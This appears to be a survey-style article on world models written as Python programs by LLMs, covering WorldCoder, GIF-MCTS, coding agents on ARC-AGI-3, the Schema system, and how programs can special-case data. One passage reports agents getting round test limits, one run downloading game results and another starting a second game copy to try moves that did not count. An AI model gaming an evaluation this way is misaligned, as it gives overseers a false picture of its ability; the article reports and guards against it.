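# World models written as programs: how agents learn readable code for environment dynamics, and what it lets people check

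## What a synthesized world model is

A world model is what an agent uses to predict the result of an action in a given situation. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a software assistant, and its world model may take almost any form, from a table of outcomes to a neural network. A synthesized world model is a program, most often in Python, that makes these predictions. An automated system, today usually a large language model (LLM), writes the code and corrects it when its predictions don't match what the agent observes. The agent then chooses what to do by running the code to test courses of action before taking any of them in the environment.

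### States, transitions, rewards and planners

Researchers describe such agents in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. A state is the set of variables that describe the environment at one moment, such as positions and whether a door is open. A transition function takes a state and an action and returns the next state or, if chance is involved, a probability distribution over next states. A reward program computes the reward for a transition and checks whether the goal has been reached. Researchers usually formalize the environment as a Markov decision process. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ) of states, actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less.

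*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes the world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, from the agent, which selects actions based on an objective. A planner connects the two. It is a search procedure that calls the transition function repeatedly, feeding each result back in with another action, until it has compared enough predicted futures to choose one.

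In a simple example, a corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. A key is in cell 2, a door is in cell 4, and cell 5 is the goal. The agent starts in cell 0 and can go left, go right, pick up the key or toggle the door.

```python
START = (0, False, False)   # cell, has_key, door_open

def transition(state, action):
    cell, has_key, door_open = state
    if action in ("left", "right"):
        target = cell + (1 if action == "right" else -1)
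        if 0 <= target <= 5 and (target != 4 or door_open):
            cell = target
    elif action == "pickup" and cell == 2:
        has_key = True
    elif action == "toggle" and cell == 3 and has_key:
        door_open = True
    return (cell, has_key, door_open)

def reward(state, action, next_state):
    reached_goal = next_state[0] == 5
    return (1 if reached_goal else 0), reached_goal
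```

Pickup works only in cell 2. Toggle opens the door only if the agent is in cell 3 and has the key. The agent can enter cell 4 only when the door is open. An action that does not apply leaves the state unchanged.

Six cells and two true-or-false variables give 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states, but the agent can reach only 14 of them: cells 0 to 3 without the key, the same four cells with the key and the door shut, and all six cells once the door is open. The other ten are written in the same format but can't occur under the rules, such as `(5, False, True)`, in which the agent stands at the goal without the key it needed to get there.

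Breadth-first search, one of the simplest planners, tries all four actions from the start, then all four from each new state, and stops when the reward program reports the goal. The shortest plan has seven actions: right, right, pickup, right, toggle, right, right. Although 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences have that length, the search needs at most 14 × 4 = 56 calls to `transition` because it skips states it has already visited. Larger problems call for other planners, such as the commonly used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many continuations and spends more of them on the moves that have done well so far.

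The choice of state variables matters as much as the rules. If the state left out `has_key`, toggling in cell 3 would sometimes open the door and sometimes do nothing from the same state, so no deterministic transition function could be correct. The state must be Markov, meaning that it contains everything that affects the next state.

Published systems divide the program differently. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) keeps the transition function and the reward program in separate Python subroutines, and only the reward program depends on the goal, which is given as an English sentence. A state is a set of objects, each with a name and two coordinates. A door also has fields for whether it is open and whether it is locked, much like the corridor example. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) uses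 a single `step` function that returns the next state, the reward and a flag for the end of the episode. Board and card games need more functions, so in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) the LLM also writes ones that list the legal moves, return what each player can see and give the odds of dice rolls and card draws.

### Weights, prompts or code

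A neural world model holds rules such as "the door needs the key" in the weights and activations of a trained network rather than in a line of Python. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that builds programs of unknown environments, contrasts its method with the two best-known examples: MuZero, which combines a learned dynamics model with tree search, and DreamerV3, which learns how to behave from trajectories generated inside a neural world model. Unlike the function above, such a network can take in raw images. But it has to learn about keys and doors from experience, and the door rule may not correspond to any single part of the network.

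Another option is to use an LLM as the world model directly. A prompt describes the state and a candidate action, and the LLM's answer serves as the predicted next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, gives the example of WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that uses GPT-4o to describe the page a click would lead to. An LLM can already predict some of what clicks, keys and doors do. But every simulated step requires a call to the LLM, so even the search of the corridor could take up to 56 calls, and small errors add up along a plan. The survey reports that LLMs score above 75% at identifying the next state but rarely above 65% at getting a whole procedure right. Further training helps a good deal. LLMs trained on recorded interactions reach about 99% on single steps in structured text games, though the gains level off only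 after some 20,000 trajectories.

In a synthesized world model, the LLM "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation of the world," as Tang and colleagues put it. The LLM writes the program, an ordinary computer runs it, and a conventional planner uses it to search for a plan. The LLM therefore needs a rough idea of how such environments work and enough programming skill to write and debug a transition function. It does not need to predict thousands of individual steps correctly, nor does it need to plan, which LLMs did badly at the time. The same LLM can also write programs for different environments without any change to its weights.

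Tang and colleagues measure the saving in LLM calls per task. Agents that consult an LLM as they act make more calls as the episode gets longer, whereas WorldCoder, once its program is right, needs at most one call for a new goal, to extend the reward program, regardless of episode length. This comparison spreads the calls used to write the program over many later tasks, so it overstates the saving for an agent that will meet an environment only once.

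Code suits some environments much better than others. Li and colleagues recommend it where transitions are fixed and someone could in principle write them down, as with game rules, software interfaces and tools that programs call. Where the outcome depends on everyday common sense, or where the agent may meet many kinds of unusual web pages, they think an LLM has to predict what happens. They add that hybrids, with a layer of code under a layer of LLM prediction, remain little explored. The corridor suits code, and so did the environments in the first experiments. Tang and colleagues assumed environments that are deterministic, fully visible to the agent and already described as lists of objects. They defended these assumptions by noting that high-level task planning for robots typically makes similar ones. That is fair, but someone still has to convert the camera images into lists of objects.

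### From schemas to Python

The idea of learning rules and then planning with them is much older than LLMs. The schema networks of Kansky and colleagues, built at the company Vicarious in 2017, are a convenient place to start. A schema is a small cause-and-effect rule over objects: if these attributes hold now, and perhaps the agent takes this action, then that attribute will hold at the next step. In corridor terms, "agent in cell 3, door open, action right" would predict "agent in cell 4". Each rule is a logical AND of its conditions, several rules that predict the same attribute combine by OR, and an object stays where it is if no rule moves it. The learning procedure looks for a rule set W that keeps down

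(prediction error) + C × (number of conditions in W),

where the constant C sets how much accuracy a simpler rule set is worth. Finding the best W exactly is infeasible except in very small environments, so the procedure adds rules greedily, one at a time. After training on the standard version of the video game Breakout, a schema network could play variants with a shifted paddle, an extra wall or several balls without further training. It relied on a vision system to supply the objects.

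Part of the motivation came from cognitive science. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) had conjectured that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new objective with little or no extra learning, and that this is hard to explain unless the player has a model of the game that can be combined with any reward function. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent on that view. Their system, EMPA, represents each game as a program in the Video Game Description Language, a small language with constructs for types of object, for what happens when two objects touch, and for winning and losing. It scores a candidate program θ by Bayes' rule,

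p(θ | states, actions) ∝ p(states | θ, actions) · p(θ),

and plans by simulating the most probable one. With only ten types of object there are already more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible programs.

EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of human players' on 79 of 90 games, based on data from 300 people. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, was more than a hundred times less efficient than people on 67 of the games. Tsividis and colleagues warn against treating Double DQN as a serious rival, since it starts each new game with no background knowledge. EMPA starts with a lot, because it receives objects and their locations in symbolic form and searches in a language designed for this sort of game.

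AutumnSynth learns programs for games in which part of the state never appears on the screen. Das, Tavares and colleagues presented it in the 2021 workshop paper *AutumnSynth*, and Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues give the full account in *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (2023). The input is a sequence of grid images with the user's clicks and key presses, and the output is a program in Autumn, a language made for this purpose. In one example, a Mario-like figure collects coins and uses up a coin each time it fires a bullet, but the display has no coin counter. The algorithm first tries to explain every change by visible events. When it finds no visible reason why some clicks produce a bullet and others do not, it adds a hidden variable to explain the difference. It recovered 27 of 30 programs in the group's own test suite and 21 of 27 games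 from Tsividis and colleagues' framework. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) also uses Autumn to write its test environments.

EMPA and AutumnSynth each relied on a specialized language to succeed. A small vocabulary keeps the search manageable, but it also limits in advance what kinds of rules the agent can learn. A general-purpose language like Python can express almost any rule, so blind search through Python programs is infeasible. LLMs made the search practical because they propose plausible programs from the start.

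Two groups reached this conclusion independently in 2024. WorldCoder, from Cornell University, appeared in February and was presented at the NeurIPS conference in December. It learns while acting in two families of grid puzzles, and GPT-4 revises the program when a prediction fails. Dainese and colleagues, at Aalto University, worked from a written description of each environment and a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They tested on 18 environments, including simulated physics with continuous quantities, and called the result a Code World Model, a name that caught on.

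A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), described the approach as a paradigm shift. In the same year, Lehrach and colleagues at DeepMind extended it to games with chance and hidden cards. They reported that their agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when Gemini chose its moves directly. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) tries to get smaller models to write such programs, and *PatchWorld* (2026) builds executable world models for the environments in which LLM agents operate. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces Lehrach and colleagues' result on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but disputes that a program's accuracy on randomly played games shows it is good enough to play with.

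Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs on their own, also use this method. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) tests such an agent on puzzle games whose rules it has to discover. The agent keeps a Python model of each game, checks it against everything seen so far, simplifies it and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. The paper calls this preliminary evidence, and the result doesn't cover the games that the benchmark's makers keep private.

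### Other uses of "code world model"

The name has come to cover several different things. The use most likely to cause confusion is *CWM*, short for Code World Model, an LLM with 32 billion parameters released by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025). Its world is the Python interpreter, an action is the execution of a line of code, and an observation is the content of the local variables. Its training data include traces of more than 120 million functions and three million records of software agents at work. CWM uses neural weights to predict what code will do, so Li and colleagues class it with learned models rather than programs. If someone had CWM write the corridor function, CWM would be the program writer, and the about fifteen lines of code it produced would be the synthesized world model.

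*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the same name for a video system. A coding agent keeps the state of an imaginary world in code and updates it as events occur. A compiler turns that state into a rough proxy video, and a video model renders the final images from it. If a player assassinates a city's ruler and leaves, the code is supposed to keep track of the unrest while the city is out of view. This system does put the dynamics in a program, but the coding agent makes up the world, so there are no recorded transitions from an independent environment to check the program against.

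*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026) uses a related term, "readable world model", for the environment's own source code. A coding agent studies this code and writes a program for choosing actions. The agent doesn't have to infer the dynamics, because the code already contains the true rules.

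## How transition code is written and corrected against observations

An agent that can't read its environment's source code has to work out the rules from what happens when it acts. Most systems use a similar loop to do this. The agent acts and stores each step as a transition record, which holds the state, the action, the next state and the reward. An LLM reads some of the records and writes a program, which the system then runs on all of them. When a prediction differs from what happened, the system sends that case back to the LLM and asks it to correct the code, a step called refinement. The loop stops when the program predicts every record correctly or the system reaches its limit on LLM calls.

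### From records to a working program

WorldCoder, the agent built by Tang and colleagues, takes at least ten actions before it writes any code. Its records also hold the goal c of the episode and a flag d for whether the episode ended. The LLM sees only a random sample of the records, but the program it writes must reproduce all of them. This exact-fit constraint is

for every (s, a, r, s′, c, d) in D: T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d),

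where D is the set of records so far, T̂ is the program's transition function and R̂(c) is its reward program for goal c. A program that gets 999 records out of 1,000 right fails. The constraint only makes sense in a deterministic environment, since no program could pass if the same action in the same state led to two different results. WorldCoder tests it again after each new action and calls the LLM only if the program no longer passes.

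Suppose that in the corridor with the key and the door, the agent's first ten actions are right, right, toggle, right, right, left, pickup, right, toggle, right. The LLM's first program encodes only that "left" and "right" move the agent, and it predicts seven of the ten next states correctly. It is wrong about the fifth step, where the shut door blocks the way, the seventh, where the agent gets the key, and the ninth, where the door opens. From these errors the LLM learns, for example, that "right" led from `(3, False, False)` to `(3, False, False)` and not to `(4, False, False)`. If it responded by making cell 4 impossible to enter, the program would get the fifth step right but the tenth wrong, because there the agent walks through the open door. Each new version therefore has to run on all the records, not just the ones that failed.

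A better correction adds the key and the door, but lets the agent pick up the key or open the door in any cell. The program now matches all ten records, but these cover only 10 of the 56 reachable state-action pairs, and the program is wrong on 6 of the others. It wrongly predicts that pickup works in cells 0, 1 and 3, and that an agent with the key can open the door from cells 0, 1 and 2. If the agent later tries to pick up the key in cell 0, nothing will happen. The new record will contradict the program, and the LLM will have to correct the program again.

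Computer scientists call this pattern counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which dates to work by Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues in 2006. A synthesizer proposes a program that fits all the examples collected so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates a specification. If the verifier finds one, the synthesizer adds it to the examples and tries again. *Schema* describes the learning of world models in these terms, but an agent in an unknown environment has no specification to check against. For a sorting routine, a programmer can specify what "sorted" means, so the verifier can search all inputs for a counterexample. The agent can check its program against old records with little computation, but it has to act to get new ones, so passing the check only shows that the program is correct for what the agent has already observed.

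Tang and colleagues explain that counterexamples are valuable because each one rules out at least the current program. A record that every remaining candidate program predicts correctly rules out none of them. If one of M candidates is correct, the agent can therefore meet at most M − 1 counterexamples before only the correct program is left. For Python programs, M is so enormous that this bound has little practical use. In practice, the number of counterexamples stays low because of the LLM's extensive prior knowledge about keys and doors.

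Tang and colleagues print a full run of WorldCoder on a grid puzzle in which the agent had to get a box from behind a locked door. At first only turning had any effect, and the first program included a comment that the other actions did not seem to affect the state. The LLM then guessed how moving forward works, because WorldCoder also requires the program to make the goal reachable. The agent walked into the locked door, and the next version of the program treated locked doors as obstacles. When the agent failed to step onto the key, the LLM guessed correctly that the agent can pick up an object in front of it. Later the agent tried to pick up the box while holding the key, and the LLM added a rule that the agent can carry only one thing. The agent had the correct program within 100 actions.

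### Choosing which program to refine

Complicated programs usually take several rounds of refinement, and any round can make the program worse. The LLM may also give different answers to the same request, so the attempts form a tree, with the first program at the root and the refined versions as branches. Olausson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that writing new programs from scratch works better than refinement for the same number of tokens. Tang and colleagues disagree, because in their experience refinement works even for programs of more than 150 lines if the system chooses well which program to refine next. Always refining the best program so far is risky, since further refinement may not improve it, but spreading the effort evenly would waste most of it on bad programs.

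This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A gambler with a limited number of pulls has to divide them between the machine that looks best and others he knows less about. Here each program is a machine, and a pull is a request to the LLM to refine that program. The reward is 1 if the new version satisfies the constraint on every record, and 0 otherwise. Every pull also adds a machine, or "arm", because the LLM can refine the new version too, so Tang and colleagues call this an "arm-acquiring bandit."

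Let θ be the probability that one refinement of a given program produces a perfect one. WorldCoder represents its uncertainty about θ with a Beta distribution, the standard choice for an unknown probability. Beta(α, β) has mean α/(α + β). A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. If h is the share of records that the program already explains, the starting distribution is

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h)), with C = 5.

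The constant C sets how much weight the search gives to the share of records a program explains. With C = 0, every new program starts out equal, and a large C makes the search greedier.

WorldCoder uses Thompson sampling to choose which program to refine. It draws one random value of θ from each program's distribution and refines the program with the highest draw. Suppose two programs explain 60% and 40% of the records. The first starts at Beta(4, 3), with mean 4/7 ≈ 0.571, and the second at Beta(3, 4), with mean 3/7 ≈ 0.429. With these distributions, the first has the higher draw about 72% of the time, so WorldCoder still chooses the second about 28% of the time.

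The search ends at the first success, so every earlier refinement is a failure, and the mean after n failed refinements is (1 + 5h)/(7 + n). For the 60% program, three failures lower the mean from 0.571 to 0.500, 0.444 and then 0.400. This is below the mean for the 40% program, which has not been refined and is now chosen in about 55% of draws between the two. In a real search, the three refinements would also have added three new programs to choose from.

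These numbers are for ranking programs and are not realistic forecasts. If a program that passes 60% of the records really had a 57% chance of becoming perfect in one step, the search would almost always end within a few calls. WorldCoder allows 50 refinements and then returns its best program, even if it still fails some records.

Tang and colleagues later published the method separately as REx, and researchers have since proposed several alternatives for code repair in general. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) lists AB-MCTS, which chooses during the search whether to widen or deepen the tree, and BG-MCTS, which accounts for the remaining budget. Like REx, both rely on scores and search statistics. The paper's own method, CodeTriage, also uses what a proposed edit would change to decide whether to pursue it.

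### Tree search over programs

Dainese and colleagues approached the same problem with Monte Carlo tree search over programs instead of moves. Their method, GIF-MCTS, is named for its three types of request to the LLM: generate, improve and fix. Each node of the tree holds a complete program.

GIF-MCTS searches a tree of programs using three kinds of request to an LLM. In a generate request, the LLM is given the opening lines of a program and writes the rest anew. Each step down the tree adds two lines to the part that is kept. In an improve request, the LLM is given the whole program and one record it predicted wrongly, and has to explain the mistake before correcting it. In a fix request, the LLM is given a program that crashes and the error message. Such a program would normally score 0 and be abandoned, even if the only problem was a typing error, so GIF-MCTS gives it a temporary score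 and allows up to three attempts at repair. The search favors branches whose programs have been accurate, but also branches it has rarely tried.

Accuracy is the average, over N records, of three equally weighted checks:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ (⅓·1[s′ᵢ = ŝ′ᵢ] + ⅓·1[rᵢ = r̂ᵢ] + ⅓·1[dᵢ = d̂ᵢ]).

Each 1[…] equals 1 if the program's prediction, marked with a hat, matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. A program still counts as correct only if it reproduces everything, but the formula gives partial credit for a record, while WorldCoder's h gives none unless every part is right. A program could get every next state wrong and still score 0.67 if it predicted all the rewards and ends of episodes correctly.

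Dainese and colleagues tested the method in 18 environments from Gymnasium, a standard library for reinforcement learning. The environments range from classic control problems to simulated robots with many joints. The agent picks from a short list of actions in some environments (discrete actions) and sets quantities such as forces in others (continuous actions). For most environments, the records came from ten trajectories, five of random actions and five of mediocre play. The accuracies below come from April and May 2024 and are outdated, since LLMs have become far better programmers.

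| LLM and number of calls | Actions | GIF-MCTS | WorldCoder, reimplemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | discrete | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | continuous | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | discrete | 0.91 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | continuous | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

GIF-MCTS is ahead in every row, but the gap is clearly larger than the errors only in the last row, which comes from a single run. The WorldCoder column is a reimplementation of the first published version, with Dainese and colleagues' prompts and with their accuracy formula in place of h. Both methods do poorly in the continuous environments. A program that always predicted that the episode continues, and got everything else wrong, would score close to 0.33 in environments where episodes rarely end. Llama 3 couldn't produce a program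 that ran for either of the two humanoid robots. Planners using the programs also performed worse than these accuracies suggest.

The difference was much larger in a simplified version of *Read to Fight Monsters*, a grid game in which the player has to work out which item defeats which monster. With GPT-4 Turbo and 50 calls, GIF-MCTS reached an accuracy of 1.00, while the reimplemented WorldCoder reached 0.64. Nobody had published this version of the game, so the LLM can't have memorized its code.

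Dainese and colleagues think their method, GIF-MCTS, does better than WorldCoder because it keeps generating different programs, whereas WorldCoder writes one from scratch and then only revises it. Accuracy fell when they removed the request to generate new programs, which supports this explanation. Their results on APPS, a set of competitive programming problems, also bear on the dispute over whether refinement is worthwhile. With Llama 3 and 20 programs per problem, independent attempts solved 23.2% of the hardest problems, WorldCoder's search solved 25.1% and GIF-MCTS solved 28.3%, each with an error of 1.3 to 1.4 points. Refinement alone therefore gained little over fresh attempts, and combining the two did best.

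### Coding agents take over the loop

In WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, a fixed procedure determines which program to work on, which failures to show the LLM and when to stop. The LLM only answers one request at a time. By 2026, the newer systems let the LLM make these decisions itself, as a coding agent with access to the full history of the game.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for why this might work without an explicit bandit. It argues that when an LLM is given its earlier attempts and their test results, its next attempt approximates Thompson sampling, meaning the LLM proposes each program about as often as that program is likely to be the right one. The paper's explanation is that LLMs train on many similar sequences, such as software repositories whose history shows failed attempts followed by a working version. The evidence is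 indirect. The programs stay varied over the rounds but become less varied as test results come in, which is consistent with Thompson sampling but would also be expected of any reasonable programmer.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Each observation in these games is a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells, so the agent has to decide what the objects are before it can write rules about them. Rodionov gave it three almost empty Python files: one for the transition function, one for reconstructing the state and drawing it, and one for the planner.

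The workspace also contains programs for testing the model. One replays the recorded attempts and compares the model's output with the recorded observations. Another checks that the planner can use the model to solve levels the agent has already completed. A third carries out a plan in the game one action at a time, compares each predicted grid with the real one and stops at the first difference. A simple control script starts the game, passes on observations and, between stretches of play, prompts Codex to simplify its model. The script contains no information about any particular game.

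The benchmark's score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and later levels count for more. The agent averaged 58.1% and fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.3% and 8 games with GPT-5.4.

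Scores on individual games varied a lot, and the stronger LLM sometimes did worse. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model too early and then keeps repairing it instead of considering a different one. A coding agent that keeps one program has to detect by itself that it is stuck, whereas WorldCoder's bandit moves to other programs after enough failures.

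Giving an agent this much freedom also let it get around the test's limits, which the older searches couldn't do. In earlier versions of the test setup, a GPT-5.5 run appears to have downloaded a record of the game's results from the internet, and a GPT-5.4 run started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Rodionov discarded these results, cut off internet access and blocked second copies.

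### Which parts of the loop help

This first agent combined several ideas, so it was impossible to tell from its scores which of them mattered. To separate their effects, Rodionov (2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*) compared four versions of a simpler Codex agent on the same 25 games. The text version had to keep only a written description of the game. The program version also had to maintain a runnable model and planner. The third version added regular requests to simplify them. The fourth added fixed interfaces and the testing programs, with the instruction that the model must reproduce every recorded attempt. This meant matching the real grid in all 4,096 cells at every step, except in animation frames and the final screens of a level. All four agents could write and run Python at any time. The table gives their average RHAE in percent;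 "high" and "xhigh" are settings for how much the LLM reasons before it answers.

| LLM and reasoning effort | Text | Program | + simplification | + testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with testing scored highest in every row, though by less than two points in two of them, and it used the most tokens. Merely having to maintain a program raised the score in one row out of four and lowered it with GPT-5.5, presumably because writing the simulator took effort away from playing. The LLM and reasoning effort often affected the score more than the version did. Rodionov ran each game only once per cell, so the small gaps mean little. In one game, the version with testing scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at xhigh,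 while the text version scored 90.6%.

He also points out that the last column doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Agents in that version were told to test but weren't forced to run the tests, and they also got ready-made interfaces and tools. No version included testing without simplification.

With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and an improved setup, Rodionov compared only the text version and the testing version, and both scored much higher than before. At xhigh effort, the testing version scored 99.0% and the text version 92.3%. At max effort, the highest setting, they scored 98.8% and 96.0%, and both completed all 183 levels. Rodionov concludes that, at least for this LLM on the public games, an agent doesn't need a persistent program to finish them efficiently. He warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so they may have been in its training data. *Schema* gives the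 model's training cutoff as February 2026, a month before the benchmark's release, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Schema

The system described in *Schema*, from September 2026, leaves even more to the LLM. Rodionov's control script asks for simplification at set times, and WorldCoder follows a fixed search. In Schema the LLM decides for itself when to revise the program, what to test, how to plan and when to act. It works with a program P of the form

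(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ),

where oₜ is what the agent observes, aₜ is its action, ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted observation and zₜ is whatever the program keeps track of between steps. The LLM also chooses what goes into z, whereas WorldCoder received its list of objects ready-made.

A testing tool replays the history Hₜ and reports the mismatch set

M(P, Hₜ) = {i < t : the prediction for step i + 1 disagrees with the observation}.

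If M is empty, the program is consistent with everything seen so far. This is WorldCoder's exact-fit constraint applied to observations. In one game, the tool found that 138 of 139 steps matched and showed the remaining one, in which a key changed color on a tile that the program treated as ordinary floor. The LLM added the missing rule, and all 139 steps matched in the next test. A search tool then found a 15-step plan. During execution, Schema compares every prediction with the result and drops the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

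One of its runs on DiG-bench, a collection of text games with hidden rules, shows how counterexamples lead the LLM to revise a rule. The agent had to find out which strings of the letters a, b, c and d the game accepts. The game accepted "a", so the LLM wrote a rule that strings must end in "a". Then the game rejected "ba", and the LLM changed the rule to require that strings start and end in "a". But the game accepted "ac", which doesn't end in "a". The LLM then tried the rule that a string needs more a's than b's, and correctly predicted that the game would accept "baa", reject "abba" and accept "cad". After twelve queries in total, the agent classified all eight strings in the quiz correctly. The third rule didn't follow mechanically from the counterexample. The LLM had to think of counting letters, and the tests could only confirm that the idea fit.

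On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Schema scored 99.2% with Claude Fable 5, while the same LLM scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With Claude Opus 4.8, the scores were 86.1% and 45.4%. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort with Schema won all 21 public DiG-bench games in the main run. It averaged 20.3 wins over three runs, compared with 18.0 without Schema. In MazeBench, a 3D world of 256 rooms, Schema with GPT-6 Astra collected 33 of 100 gems. The median among the 50 best human players was 29, and the best had 80.

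In an ablation with Opus 4.8 on the ten ARC-AGI-3 games that took people the most actions, the full system scored 72.9%. It scored 62.3% without the tool for replaying the history, 59.2% without the planning tools, and 58.8% with written notes in place of the program. Removing the check of predictions after each action lowered the score most, to 52.4%. In one level without this check, the agent wrongly believed that refueling stations could be reused and committed to a 43-step plan. The first step contradicted its prediction because the station vanished after use, but the agent carried out the other 42 steps and ran out of energy.

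A game about mirrored shapes shows most clearly why the program should be replayed against the whole history. Without the replay tool, the LLM changed how the program identifies the piece the player is moving, to explain a confusing situation on level 3. This broke the rule for level 1, where the program had correctly predicted all 16 steps tested and now predicted only 1 of them. With the tool, the final program reproduced 267 of 268 steps. Schema doesn't require an exact fit, so the LLM may keep playing with a program known to be slightly wrong.

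Schema's ablation shows a larger benefit from the program than Rodionov's does, but the comparison with ordinary coding agents needs care. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, Schema scored 96.7% and plain Codex scored 62.3%. Rodionov's text version also ran on Codex, with the same LLM and effort, and was not required to maintain a program. It scored 96.0%. Two Codex setups without a required program thus differ by more than 30 points, about as much as Schema gains over plain Codex. Rodionov's version asked the agent to keep a description of the game's rules, explain each failed attempt and, after long trouble on a level, look for evidence it had missed. Prompts like these may account for a good part of the apparent benefit of writing the model as code.

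## How a program can fit the data by special-casing it

A program can reproduce every record and still have the wrong rules. In the corridor, the agent's first ten actions included one collision with the shut door, when it tried to go right from cell 3 without the key. An LLM could account for that record with any of these conditions:

```python
blocked = target == 4 and not door_open                      # A
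blocked = action == "right" and cell == 3 and not has_key    # B
blocked = (state, action) == ((3, False, False), "right")    # C
```

A is the rule. B describes the occasion when the agent hit the door, and C stores the record. B and C special-case the data, meaning they fit observed transitions with conditions that name those particular cases. If the rest of the program is correct, all three versions reproduce all ten records, because the next time the agent tried the door, it had the key and the door was open.

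They differ when the agent has the key but hasn't opened the door. A correctly predicts that the agent stays in cell 3, while B and C predict that it walks through the shut door. This is their only mistake on the 56 reachable state-action pairs, so both are correct on about 98% of them. Breadth-first search with B finds a route of six actions (right, right, pickup, right, right, right), but the plan fails because the last two leave the agent in cell 3.

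The LLM could repair C by storing this second collision too. C would then be right on all 56 pairs, since the shut door stops the agent in only two reachable states. In an environment this small, a list of cases can make the same predictions as the general rule. But if a new level has the door in cell 3, B lets the agent walk through it from cell 2 and then stops it on the far side, where there is no door. A also fails, because it hard-codes cell 4. A program that gets both levels right has to keep the door's position in the state and use the condition `target == door and not door_open`. Whether a literal number counts as a special case therefore depends on which situations the program has to cover.

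### Why refinement invites special cases

The LLM can always fix a failed case by adding a branch that returns the observed result for that state and action. In a deterministic environment, the new branch can't make the program wrong on any other record, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. Memorizing the case is therefore a safer way to pass the acceptance test than changing a general rule, which can break predictions that were right before.

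The search methods also encourage special-casing. WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS both favor programs that explain a larger share of the records, and each memorized case raises that share. A lookup table of the whole history would satisfy WorldCoder's exact-fit constraint but predict nothing about any other state.

In the search by Dainese and colleagues, the number of LLM calls limits how many records a program can special-case. Each improve request shows the LLM one record that the program predicted wrongly, so 50 calls can reveal at most 50 records. Ten trajectories of 100 steps contain 1,000 records, so memorizing all 50 would add at most five percentage points to the accuracy. A coding agent doesn't have this limit because it can open the file with the full history and copy it.

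There seems to be no published figure for how often LLMs special-case transition functions, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested LLMs on puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The LLMs sometimes gave a separate rule for each example. In one puzzle, OpenAI's o3 linked the output shape to the number of colored cells in each example and ignored the gray template that showed the shape. Such rules can still give the right test answer by coincidence.

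*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* describes an experiment in which an LLM could easily have special-cased the data but didn't. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for a small chess-like game from rules that left out a tiebreak, which gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are alive after 100 moves. In ten of the 20 runs, the tiebreak had decided at least one of the recorded games, so the records contradicted the written rules. The LLM had up to five rounds to correct each program against the same games, but none of these ten programs reached full accuracy. Their accuracy stalled between 0.83 and 0.999. At 0.999, only about one record in a thousand was still wrong, so adding a branch or two for those records might have been enough to pass. The LLM apparently followed the written rules where the records contradicted them. LLMs that get no written rules may behave differently.

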